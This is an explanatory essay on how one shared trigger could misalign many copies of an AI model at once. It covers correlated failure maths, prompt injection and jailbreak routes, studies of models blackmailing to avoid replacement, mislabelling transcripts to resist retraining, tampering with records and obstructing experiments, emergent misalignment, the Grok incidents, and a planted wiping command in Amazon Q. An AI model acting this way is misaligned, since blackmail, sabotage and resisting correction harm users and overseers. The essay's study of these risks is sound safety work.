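# Simultaneous misalignment of many AI model instances from one shared trigger

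## The question: can numbers replace persistence?

In simultaneous misalignment, many running copies of one AI model read the same thing and, as a result, begin at about the same time to pursue aims that their developers and users would reject. Companies run thousands or millions of copies of a popular model at once. The copies share their training and read much of the same material, so a text that misaligns one might misalign many others. At least one serious case has occurred. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents that should have been working in isolation from one another read a common message board and joined one attack.

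### An email assistant with a million users

A million people might use the same email assistant, which runs on a language model. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and normally stay fixed while people use the product. The company runs as many copies of the model as the work requires, and each running copy, which handles one conversation or task, is called an instance. If one user's assistant is sorting an inbox while another's drafts a reply, two instances are running. They have identical weights and, apart from some randomness in how the model picks its words, differ only in the text they are processing.

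An instance's context is what it can read while it works, such as the user's requests, the emails it opens, web pages and tool results. The company also writes standing instructions, called the system prompt, and its software puts the same ones into every instance's context (one line might be "never send money without asking"). The context usually disappears when the task ends. The next instance starts from the weights, the system prompt and any notes the product has saved.

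The assistant is also an agent, so it can take actions such as sending mail or buying things, while a plain chatbot only answers. Two familiar kinds of misbehaviour start from text. A jailbreak is a prompt, usually from the user, that gets a model to drop its safety rules, as when someone pastes a paragraph from a forum and the assistant agrees to write phishing emails. In a prompt injection, the text comes from an outside source, as when an incoming email contains an instruction to forward the user's bank statements and the assistant follows it. On the day Meta released Muse, a personal agent, in September 2026, Sheasha (2026) warned in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that any such agent "will sometimes be attacked via the data it reads".

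Both are triggers, meaning inputs that make an otherwise well-behaved instance act in a misaligned way. A trigger doesn't require an attacker, since a badly worded sentence in the system prompt could have the same effect. An instance's stance is the goal or attitude it acts on while the trigger is in its context.

### Why takeover arguments assume goals that last

Arguments that AI systems could take control from humanity usually involve a long plan. A system with the wrong goal behaves well in testing, because its developers would otherwise retrain it. It keeps behaving well once deployed, collects money, access and trust, and turns on people only when they can no longer stop it. At every stage, the system gives something up now for a later benefit, which makes sense only if it will still have the same goal then. The plan therefore requires the goal to persist, either within one instance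 or across the instances that follow it.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a plan takes twenty steps, a different instance carries out each step, and each instance independently has a 90% chance of holding the misaligned stance. The chance that all twenty hold it is about 12%. If each instance has only a 10% chance, that falls to one in a hundred quintillion. An instance without the stance may also tell someone what the earlier ones were doing, which is worse for the plan than failing to help.

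One objection to applying these arguments to language models is that a model sees only its current input. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* calls models "in some sense stateless" for this reason. An assistant that opens a malicious email may misbehave until its task ends ten minutes later, but the next instance to start has never seen the email. If misalignment lasts only as long as the text that caused it, no instance stays misaligned long enough to carry the plan through.

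Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, answers that misalignment can persist in text after the instance that wrote it has ended. A misaligned instance can leave traces in shared code, memory files, system prompts or on the internet, where later instances read them. This is deployment-time spread, in which misalignment becomes more common among instances after release through what they read and write. Redwood considers it the most plausible near-term route to AI that works consistently against its developers, partly because instances with ambitious long-term goals would tend to spread those goals. It also judged this outcome quite unlikely with the models of the time.

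The reply considered here replaces persistence with breadth, the number of instances that hold the same misaligned stance at the same time. Suppose 50,000 assistants adopt the same misaligned stance for the same ten minutes. Even if none of them remembers it afterwards, together they have done 500,000 minutes of work, nearly a year of continuous running for a single instance.

Adding up the instances' work somewhat overstates how well numbers can replace persistence. The total matters only for work that many instances can do in parallel, and a plan whose tenth step depends on the result of the ninth does not get much shorter with more instances. Redwood Research notes that AIs whose misaligned goals concern only the current task or instance might be more willing to risk getting caught, since they cannot wait for a better moment. Briefly misaligned instances would therefore tend to act immediately,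 which helps them act together without agreeing on a time but also makes them easier to detect.

### Christiano's "correlated automation failure"

The main early statement of the danger of many AI systems failing together is *What failure looks like* (2019), by Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. In the essay's second part, he supposes that training sometimes produces systems that seek influence. Such systems would score well, because scoring well is a good way to gain influence. At first they make themselves useful and look harmless. Occasionally one fails badly, and people deal with it. If people handle the small failures well, they may never see a medium-sized one that would warn them.

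In Christiano's scenario, society eventually depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover from a "correlated automation failure". He expects the failure to come during a period of heightened vulnerability, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A local shock causes a few automated systems to fail. Their failure enlarges the disturbance, which exposes more systems to conditions unlike those in their training, and these start to fail too. Frightened people make the situation worse. Meanwhile, influence-seeking systems now have more to gain from holding influence after the catastrophe than from continuing to cooperate.

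That last step is the closest his account comes to a shared trigger. The systems don't need to exchange messages, because each faces the same situation and has the same reason to stop cooperating. But the cause is a crisis spreading through the world rather than one text. The failing systems also vary (his examples include an automated corporation and a law enforcement system), while this section is about copies of one model.

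The larger difference is that Christiano's systems had their goals all along, and the crisis only makes it worthwhile to act on them. In his view, such a catastrophe differs from a normal accident because powerful influence-seeking systems remain afterwards and people probably cannot get rid of them. He kept this emphasis in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, where he imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI workers, collectively far more powerful than humans, and eventually finding that they could not reverse the change. By that standard, a million assistants misbehaving for ten minutes and then returning to their normal work would be a very large accident, unless they did irreversible damage or put something lasting in place during that time. Christiano's essay therefore supports the claim that correlation is dangerous, but gives much less support to the claim that it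 is dangerous even without lasting goals.

Engineers call it common-cause failure when many units fail at once because of one shared cause. An average failure rate does not reveal this pattern. Suppose each of the million email assistants misbehaves on one day in a hundred. If the failures are independent, about 10,000 assistants misbehave every day, in unrelated ways, and the company can count them and work on the problem. If the failures all have one cause, nothing happens for ninety-nine days and every assistant fails on the hundredth, though the average is the same. Dung and Mai (2025) similarly argue that combining several alignment techniques works only to the extent that they do not fail in the same circumstances. The same logic applies to AI instances.

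### Five links

For breadth to stand in for persistence, five things must all hold.

1. Reach: the trigger gets into the contexts of a large share of the running instances within a short period. Three sections test this, one for each way in: *Inputs the operator puts in every context*, *Viral jailbreaks and texts that many agents read*, and *Messages that agents pass on to one another*.
2. Uptake: an instance that has read the trigger has a substantial chance of adopting the misaligned stance. The evidence is in *How alike copies of one model respond to the same input*.
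3. Direction: the stances point the same way. If a text leads some assistants to insult their users and others to delete mail, the result is a mess, but nothing is working towards one end. The section on how alike copies respond covers this as well.
4. Sum: what the instances do adds up to serious harm, which is the subject of *What many briefly misaligned instances could do together*.
5. Window: all this happens between the moment the first instances adopt the stance and the moment someone removes the trigger or stops the instances. *Noticing and stopping a failure that hits many instances at once* deals with it.

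*The 2026 message boards: hundreds of agents join one attack* follows the whole chain through one real case.

A rough formula connects some of these quantities. Let N be the number of running instances, r the reach over a period T, u the uptake, and d the time for which a stance lasts once an instance has adopted it. If the reading is spread evenly over the period and d is shorter than T, then

breadth ≈ N × r × u × (d / T).

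With a million assistants running around the clock, a reach of 10% over one day and an uptake of 5%, the trigger turns 5,000 assistants in the course of the day. If each stance lasts ten minutes, however, only about 35 assistants hold it at any given moment. To have all 5,000 at once, either the stance must last all day or the assistants must all read the trigger within a few minutes of one another. Persistence has not dropped out of the problem, then. A short-lived stance can be broad only if the timing is tight. (Harms that simply accumulate, such as leaked passwords, are less sensitive to this, because it hardly matters whether the leaks coincide.)

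One also cannot estimate the five links separately and multiply them, because they are unlikely to be independent. An input that reaches every instance also reaches the operator's own staff and test accounts, so high reach may shorten the window. A trigger with high uptake is more likely to show up in testing before release, if the testers try something like it. Redwood Research doubts that they always will, since some misalignment may arise only on inputs that occur in real use. Uptake and direction probably rise together, because identical weights are a reason to expect both.

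### Three routes for a trigger

The operator can place an input in every context, most obviously through the system prompt. Meta has also written detailed instructions, called SKILLs, on how Muse should use each outside service that a person connects to it, such as email. An error or a malicious edit in one of these files could reach every agent that uses the service. Because the operator controls the files centrally, it can also withdraw a bad one.

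In a second route, many instances happen to read the same text, which requires no access to the operator. The email assistant might find the text in a newsletter with 200,000 subscribers, or a shopping agent might find it on a popular product's page. Reach then depends on how many agents open the text before somebody takes it down.

Instances can also pass messages to one another. A trigger can then start in a single context and spread, as long as the instances that adopt the stance also send it on. New products are giving agents more ways to exchange messages. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, are to get their own email addresses. The announced purpose is to let users forward threads they want help with, and how easily a trigger could spread this way will depend largely on whose mail a Dot accepts. Meta is working with partners including Shopify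 and Walmart on a Personal Agent Protocol, a standard for how people's agents deal securely with the agents of businesses.

Some defences against one route do little against another. According to Sheasha, each Muse user has a separate virtual machine in the cloud, and a component called Sentinel stands between the agent and the outside world and cannot be overridden by the agent. Separate machines should make it hard for one hijacked agent to reach another user's data, but they do not make the agents independent. Ten thousand well-isolated agents that open the same web page still process the same text with the same weights, and if Meta's classifiers for prompt injection miss that text on one machine, they will quite possibly miss it on the others.

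### How many agents run on one model

Mark Zuckerberg told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse agents between 8 September and 21 October 2026, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Only a quarter of them, about 2.5 million people, used their agents daily. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* drew on internal data from a few weeks after the launch, which showed more than 4 million weekly users, of whom more than 3 million gave the agent at least one prompt in a week.

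The number of users could overstate or understate the number of instances running at once. Most agents are idle most of the time. If 2.5 million agents each worked for half an hour a day (an assumption, not a measurement), an average of about 52,000 would be running at any moment. But Muse also works in the background and launches what Sheasha calls "swarms of subagents", so one user may account for many instances.

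Public figures give only an upper limit on the number of active dots. OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026 for Pro subscribers and opened them to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide on 2 December. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* also lists business plans. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports more than 100 million paying subscribers, but OpenAI does not appear to have published how many of them have an active dot. ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users (OpenAI, *DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026) account for a much larger pool of instances, though many of those instances will be answering questions and have little power to act.

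The most important number is the count of instances running on a single set of weights, which is smaller than any of these totals. *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026) reports that Muse ran on a model named Muse Spark at launch. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives said Dots would use GPT-6 Astra. A text that misaligns one of these models may not affect the other. Even Muse's instances may run on different models, since Meta charges extra for more advanced ones. Still, a product with millions of weekly users and one default model could plausibly have tens of thousands of near-identical instances working at any hour of the day.

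## How alike copies of one model respond to the same input

Tens of thousands of instances with identical weights can have a significant combined effect only if they react similarly to what they read. Measured uptake ranges from zero to nearly 100%, depending on the model and, to a surprising extent, on small details of the context. There is less evidence on whether copies respond in the same direction, but it suggests that they agree fairly well on short tasks and diverge on long ones.

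### Same weights, same odds

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it uses its weights and context to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two instances with the same weights and the same context compute the same probabilities, so if one has a 30% chance of obeying a malicious email, the other does too.

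Copies given the same input can still answer differently, because the software picks tokens at random, separately for each copy. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. Small differences can grow, since each token becomes part of the context for the next. A copy whose reply opens with an apology will probably go on to refuse, while one that opens with "Sure" will probably comply.

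This randomness affects which instances misbehave but has little effect on how many. If 10,000 instances read the email in identical contexts and each has a 30% chance of obeying, about 3,000 will obey, with a standard deviation of about 46.

Differences in context matter more, because they change how likely each response is. One email assistant might read the malicious message after processing forty invoices, and another while handling correspondence about a divorce. Their users have given them different instructions, and one may have a tool for sending money while the other can only read and summarise. An assistant without the tool might adopt the same stance but could act on it only by writing a misleading summary.

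Researchers can simulate 100 instances reading the same text in the same surroundings by running one model 100 times on one prompt. Most of the evidence on uptake comes from experiments of this kind.

### Why an average failure rate misleads

On average, a trigger turns N × r × u instances (running instances times reach times uptake), but the actual number may stray far from that. To see how far, let N now count only the instances that have read the input, and let u be their failure rate averaged over all the inputs that might turn up, since nobody knows beforehand which one will. Let c be the correlation between any two instances, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The variance of the number of failures is then

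N × u × (1 − u) × [1 + (N − 1) × c].

For 10,000 instances and an average failure rate of 1%, this gives the following spread, with one standard deviation after the ± sign.

| Correlation c | Instances that fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 ± 10 |
| 0.001 | 100 ± 33 |
| 0.01 | 100 ± 100 |
| 0.1 | 100 ± 315 |
| 1 | 100 ± 995 |

The first row matches the email assistants that fail independently. The last row matches those that fail from a common cause, where one input in a hundred misaligns all 10,000 instances and the others misalign none. Because (N − 1) multiplies c, even a correlation of 0.01, which would look negligible in most statistical analyses, makes the spread as large as the average.

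A developer who tries 10,000 different inputs once each will see about 100 failures whether every run has an independent 1% chance of failing or 1% of inputs are triggers that make every copy fail. Rerunning the failed inputs would show which is true, because about 1% of them would fail again in the first case and all of them would in the second. If 1% of inputs are triggers, a test set of only 100 inputs has a 37% chance of containing none.

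The correlation also has a simple link to uptake. Let a fraction q of all inputs be triggers, each of which turns a reader with probability p, and let every other input be harmless. The average failure rate is then qp, and two instances that read the same input both fail with probability qp². This makes the correlation

c = p × (1 − q) / (1 − qp),

which is close to p when triggers are rare. A rare trigger with an uptake of 20% therefore produces a correlation of about 0.2. It turns 2,000 out of 10,000 readers on the day it arrives, after a long run of days on which nothing happened. An input does not have to turn everyone to be a serious common cause.

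### Anthropic's blackmail scenario

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) is the best-known measurement of this kind. The model under test plays Alex, an agent that reads a fictional company's email and can send messages without approval. Its system prompt includes an instruction to serve American interests. The emails show that the company is adopting a global outlook, that an executive named Kyle is about to replace Alex with a model that shares this outlook, and that Kyle is having an affair. The researchers ran the scenario 100 times on each of 16 models and counted how often each model used the affair to try to stop its replacement.

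Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80%, GPT-4o in 15% and Llama 4 Maverick in none. In a control version without the threat of replacement or the conflict of goals, no model blackmailed anyone. The same Claude Opus 4 weights therefore never produced blackmail in one context and almost always did in the other, which is close to the last row of the table. If a thousand copies of Claude Opus 4 had opened that inbox, one would expect about 960 of them to resort to blackmail.

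The 96% figure should be discounted somewhat as an estimate of how often a stray email would cause misbehaviour. The researchers deliberately closed off every peaceful way for the model to protect its goal, and they tested and revised the prompts on two Claude models until misbehaviour became common. The figure is therefore closer to what someone skilled at writing triggers could achieve than to what would happen by accident.

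The blackmail rate also depended heavily on the rest of the context. An instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage cut Opus 4's rate from 96% to 37%. Removing the goal conflict but keeping the threat of replacement lowered Opus 4's rate only to 86%, while GPT-4.1's fell from 80% to about zero. Two products built on GPT-4.1 with different system prompts might therefore react to the same emails in opposite ways.

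Some newer models rarely or never blackmail in this evaluation, but others still do so often. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026), no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in it. The company attributes the earlier behaviour mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat and included no tool use. The LessWrong post *From 8B to frontier* (2026) extended the test to 22 models, with 100 runs per condition. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never blackmailed and GPT-5.4 did so in at most 1% of runs, but DeepSeek V3.2 reached 94% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 95%.

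A score of zero in 100 runs is encouraging, but it is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which would be 300 instances in 10,000. Part of the improvement may also come from models getting better at recognizing this well-known scenario as a test. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also scored zero, identified it as a test and gave that as one of its reasons for refusing. In Anthropic's original study, when the researchers asked Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being evaluated.

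Training a model against one trigger also leaves others in place. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on artificial scenarios similar to the blackmail test, but misbehaved much more often than later models in situations unlike those scenarios.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found a one-sentence trigger for the newer Claude models. They had each model act as an automated judge and label 18 transcripts as compliant or non-compliant with the operator's instructions. In every transcript, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refuses on ethical grounds to do what its operator asks, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". The trigger sentence described what would happen to the labels.

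Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 calls when told that transcripts labelled non-compliant would be used to train such behaviour out of future models. The error rate was 3.3% when it was told that transcripts with the other label would be used this way instead. Opus 4.7, which never blackmailed in either evaluation, mislabelled 83.3% of the transcripts when given the first version. In its written reasoning for one case, it treated the whole setup as an attempt to manipulate its training.

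One wrong label does little damage, but companies give judging work to thousands of instances with the same prompt, so this is a realistic setting for a shared trigger. The result shows that triggers affecting a large share of instances still exist for models with excellent scores elsewhere. It doesn't show how common such triggers are, because the researchers searched for scenarios that would produce failures.

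### Misalignment that appears only in some contexts

In these experiments, the trigger gives the model a reason to misbehave. Other triggers look harmless because their effect comes from an accident of training. Research on these triggers began with emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general.

Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit, found the effect by chance, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained it further, on a small dataset of 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers programming requests with insecure code and gives no warning. When asked unrelated questions, the resulting model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans or suggested that a bored user try expired medication. It gave clearly misaligned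 answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did.

Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, described such models as probabilistic and "not coherent", because the same question sometimes gets a nice answer and sometimes a malicious one. A model like this resembles the first row of the table. Its copies misbehave at a fairly steady rate, and any reasonable test before release would catch the misbehavior.

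*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that common remedies can hide this problem without removing it. The researchers mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, as a developer might do to dilute bad data, and took 100 answers to each test question. On plain questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. The researchers then added a harmless system prompt instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python text. GPT-4o's rate rose to 22.3% with 20% insecure code in the training mixture and to 25.0% with 90%. GPT-4.1's rates under the same conditions were 31.2% and 43.3%.

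The cue can be a topic as well as a format. After training on a mixture in which one recipe in five was a fish dish with a poisonous ingredient, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, but gave none to a user who was bored on a road trip.

The most extreme case involves inoculation prompting. Developers using this method add a system prompt during training that gives an innocent explanation for bad examples, so that the model does not learn to behave that way in general. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that leads a model to take on the identity of Adolf Hitler, with a system prompt asking it to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of the trained models rarely or never gave Hitler as their name without the prompt, but nearly 100% of answers did when the prompt was put back in the context. Even an instruction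 never to adopt unexpected characters often had the same effect.

However, it is much easier to get a model to claim a name than to misbehave broadly. On general questions, the same prompt raised the share of misaligned answers only from 6% to 13%, so the near-100% figure is a poor estimate of how many instances would do harm.

The experiment also separates the effect of shared weights from the effect of a shared training data and method. The team trained ten versions of the model on identical data, changing only the random numbers used in training. One mild prompt, asking the model to be funny when roleplaying, made some versions identify as Hitler 90% of the time and others never. A company that served several such versions would presumably have smaller simultaneous failures than one that gave every user the same weights, but it would also be more likely to have at least one susceptible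 version in use.

Filtering out bad training data would not remove the problem entirely. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small open models on advice that is harmless in its original context, such as choosing animals by sex when breeding livestock. The models then gave misaligned answers to questions about equality between men and women 29% to 51% of the time, up from at most 3.4%. On the standard questions for emergent misalignment, the rate stayed below 2%. In a parallel experiment on privacy, rewording the questions weakened the effect but did not remove it.

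The shared input can be a topic rather than a single text. Thousands of people asking about hiring in their own words could set off the same fault. They would usually ask on different days, so the failures would be spread out over time, but a news story or a new law could lead many of them to ask at once.

These experiments are deliberately artificial, so 25% and 51% are not estimates for a commercial product. They matter for testing because real training sets contain some bad examples among many good ones, the condition under which Dubiński and colleagues got models that looked clean on ordinary questions. If a released model has such a fault, the average in the developer's report will look fine, and the correlation between copies will become apparent only when a common format or topic brings out the behaviour.

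### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

High uptake does little to help an attacker or advance a misaligned goal if the instances work against one another. In another scenario from Lynch and colleagues, GPT-5.5 runs on the laptop of a startup founder who is hiding from his investors that he paid himself $35,000. The model's weights and the scenario were the same in every run, but its behavior differed. In 13 of 20 runs, it tampered with company records in a way that could conceal evidence. In some other runs, it passed the evidence to a lawyer and, against the founder's orders, warned the investors.

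Gemini 3.1 Pro behaved more consistently when it was working as a research agent and objected to an experiment on another model. It obstructed the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, secretly in 11 and openly in 8. Its methods varied between replacing data files, editing settings and putting the job on hold.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, offer a way to measure this. They split a model's error into two parts:

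error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, such as a tendency to choose the same wrong answer every time. Variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It runs from 0, when all attempts make the same mistake, to 1, when the mistakes have no pattern.

Across many instances, random errors largely cancel, while a shared bias adds up. Suppose each of 10,000 shopping agents nudges the price of a product by a shared amount of 0.1 plus an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The shared nudges total 1,000, but the random ones total only roughly ±100, because their sum grows with the square root of the number of agents. Any single agent would look erratic, with 99% of its mean squared error coming from variance, yet the total moves in the shared direction. In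 this simple model, the shared part exceeds the typical random total once there are more than about a hundred agents.

Hägele and colleagues observed the same pattern in answers from o4-mini, an OpenAI model. When they averaged groups of up to 32 answers, the variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, but the bias did not change.

Harms cancel out only when one can undo another, as when a price goes up and then comes back down. Leaking a second password does not undo the first leak.

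One study gave frontier models from mid-2025 multiple-choice science questions, programming jobs and questions about the models' own safety, with at least 30 attempts at most tasks. Its main finding was that the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance between attempts. Because harder questions also take longer, the team compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts varied more than the shorter half but was about equally accurate.

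The effect of greater capability was mixed. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were about equally consistent or slightly less so.

If this also holds for misaligned instances, it limits what a large number of copies can do together. Ten thousand copies that each take one short harmful action would mostly take the same action, but copies that each pursue a hundred-step plan would gradually diverge. Lynch and colleagues' judges, which only had to give a single label, fit the pattern for short actions.

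In *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), RobertM objects that the paper uses "incoherence" to mean only a ratio. A model with a tiny variance and a far tinier bias would therefore count as extremely incoherent even if it hardly ever made a mistake, and it might still pursue a goal of its own with great skill. RobertM also reads most of the results on model size as showing either no change in incoherence or more consistent errors in larger models.

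Members of the team conceded part of this in replies to RobertM's post. One would now call the measure "cross-sample error-consistency", and they toned down their summary of the work. But they defended the central inference, arguing that if variance dominates, an unintended goal will not be consistent across instances.

RobertM's objection seems right as an argument about one powerful AI. For many copies of a model, though, consistency across samples is the quantity of interest, so the measure is more useful here than in the debate it was designed for. It still gives limited reassurance because, as with the shopping agents, a small shared bias can dominate the total even at 99% incoherence.

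*Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* (2026) questions the result on reasoning length. A long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the available answers than a short one, so the variation in answers may come from the questions rather than the models. This matters more for predicting how future models will behave than for estimating how alike today's copies are, since today's copies vary in their answers whatever the cause.

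A larger gap is that these tasks contained no trigger. They had correct answers, which the models were presumably trying to find. A text that gives every copy the same goal adds a bias that ordinary mistakes lack. The blackmail runs suggest how strong that bias can be, although the researchers had designed the scenario to leave one obvious move. Even then, one copy of Claude Sonnet 3.6 improvised by writing to Kyle's wife, and one copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash told the whole company about the affair, though both were still trying to prevent the replacement. The most useful measurement would be how long a shared goal keeps many copies aligned with one another on a long task, but nobody seems to have made it.

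### How far different models fail together

Using several different models limits common-cause failure less than it should, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

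Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when both their companies and their designs differed. If that trend has continued, the best models of 2026 are less independent than people might expect from the number of brand names.

The team also simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of this agreement is legitimate because some applicants really are weaker, but the result shows that mixing models may add little diversity. A monitor built on a different model may likewise share the blind spots of the model it watches, which matters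 for the section on noticing and stopping failures.

Shared mistakes about facts do not imply shared misalignment, and newer evidence suggests that misalignment varies between models. In *From 8B to frontier*, blackmail rates in the same scenario ranged from 0% to 99% across models. In Lynch and colleagues' labelling experiment, the sentence that led Claude models to mislabel transcripts had much less effect on other models. GPT-5.5 mislabelled 11.1% of the transcripts, Kimi K2.6 14.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.1%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Claude, because the researchers chose transcripts about AI welfare and surveillance, on which Claude models tend to hold firm views. A different selection might have affected another company's models more.

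All five Claude models tested with that sentence mislabelled between 62% and 86% of the transcripts, although they have different weights and belong to different generations. Companies tend to reuse their training methods and their ideas of good character, and a trigger that exploits these can apparently work across different models. Such a trigger puts more instances at risk than those running on one set of weights, and may affect most of the instances a company has deployed.

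## Inputs the operator puts in every context

A trigger can affect most of a company's instances only if most of them read it, and the surest way for that to happen is for the operator to put the text in every context. Besides the system prompt and configuration files such as Meta's SKILLs, this route includes tool descriptions, the short texts that tell a model what each of its tools does and when to use it. A software update can change any of these overnight. (An evaluation that sets every agent the same impossible task is also a shared input, and *The 2026 message boards: hundreds of agents join one attack* describes one.)

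A trigger in the system prompt avoids the timing problem that left only about 35 of the million email assistants misaligned at any given moment, because every instance has the trigger in context for its whole task. If it misaligns instances at the same 5% rate, about 50,000 assistants are misaligned at once. This continues for as long as the text stays in the prompt, even if individual instances are short-lived, because each new one gets the same text.

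### Grok calls itself MechaHitler

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. On the social network X, it answers in public when users tag it. Each reply is in effect the work of a separate instance, whose context holds xAI's instructions and the thread it is answering. Over the 4 July weekend in 2025, xAI changed Grok's published instructions so that it would not shy away from politically incorrect claims, according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*

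A few days later, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the software around the bot brought back old instructions that were no longer meant to be in use. xAI blames this change for what followed, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation at length. xAI singled out three passages in the instructions. One told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending the politically correct. Another told it to work out the tone, context and language of a post and "reflect that in your response". The third told it to write engaging replies, as a human would, without repeating what the post had already covered.

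None of these lines mentions Hitler or Jews, and a reviewer might well have approved them as style instructions. They resemble the harmless formatting instruction that brought out misaligned answers in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments.

According to xAI, the lines led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its values and to go along with earlier posts in a thread on X, including hateful ones. If someone wrote something extreme and tagged Grok, its reply tended to be extreme too. Threads also contain Grok's earlier replies, so one bad answer presumably made another more likely.

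Grok seems to have picked up the name "MechaHitler" by mirroring a user. Know Your Meme's *MechaHitler (Grok)* reports that Grok mostly used the name for itself in replies to one user's post that already contained it. Engadget reports that some of the replies praising Hitler or referring to the Nazis came without any such prompting, so mirroring does not explain everything.

The trigger therefore had two parts. xAI supplied the first to nearly every instance on X, while the second came from the thread and reached far fewer. An instance answering a question about football scores probably behaved normally. xAI does not appear to have published the share of replies that were extremist, so it is unknown what proportion of instances responded to the trigger.

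xAI staff noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July. They removed instructions in turn to see which ones mattered (ablation). The update was live for 16 hours, until xAI paused the bot at about 3 p.m. Pacific time. The company then deleted the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt.

xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). Musk was less sure. On 12 July he complained of having spent several hours trying to use the system prompt to keep Grok away from both "woke" answers and MechaHitler, and blamed "garbage" in the underlying model, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025). The two accounts are compatible. Deleting a few lines ended the outburst,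 but the weights determine how little text it takes to start one.

Within about a week of the instructions being removed, users who asked the newly released Grok 4 for its surname could still get "MechaHitler" as the answer. The programmer Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the model had no surname, searched the internet for one and found the viral meme. xAI then added a line to the system prompt telling Grok not to trust outside sources about its identity.

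Redwood Research cites the MechaHitler episode as an example of character traits spreading during a deployment. xAI's account of the first 16 hours fits a common cause better, with some feedback within individual threads. The surname problem is closer to Redwood's idea, because the output of earlier instances changed the answers of later ones. This happened even though the later instances ran on a newer model and the operator had removed the original text. However, repeating a name found in a web search is very different from adopting a goal.

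### An unauthorised edit in May 2025

Two months earlier, at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, someone changed the prompt for the Grok bot on X without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. For a few hours, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes it doing so even when a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics.

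Here the operator's text was enough by itself, without an extremist thread. It also specified what to say, so the instances' answers all shifted in the same direction. The cause was unusually easy to find. When a user asked Grok why it was obsessed with the subject, it replied that its creators had instructed it to address the subject, according to an agency report on SpaceDaily. An instance can sometimes report this kind of trigger because the text is in its context.

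xAI reversed the change and said that someone had circumvented its review process for prompts, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports. It promised to publish its system prompts, tighten the review and set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock. The July failure came less than eight weeks later by a different path. A check on employees who edit the prompt would not necessarily catch old instructions that return with a software update.

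### Outsiders who reached the shared text

An operator's control over shared text also makes that text attractive to attackers. Amazon Q is an AI assistant that programmers can add to the code editor Visual Studio Code. In July 2025 Amazon shipped a version containing an outside hacker's instructions to wipe the user's computer, as 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* first reported. The hacker claimed to be exposing Amazon's "security theater".

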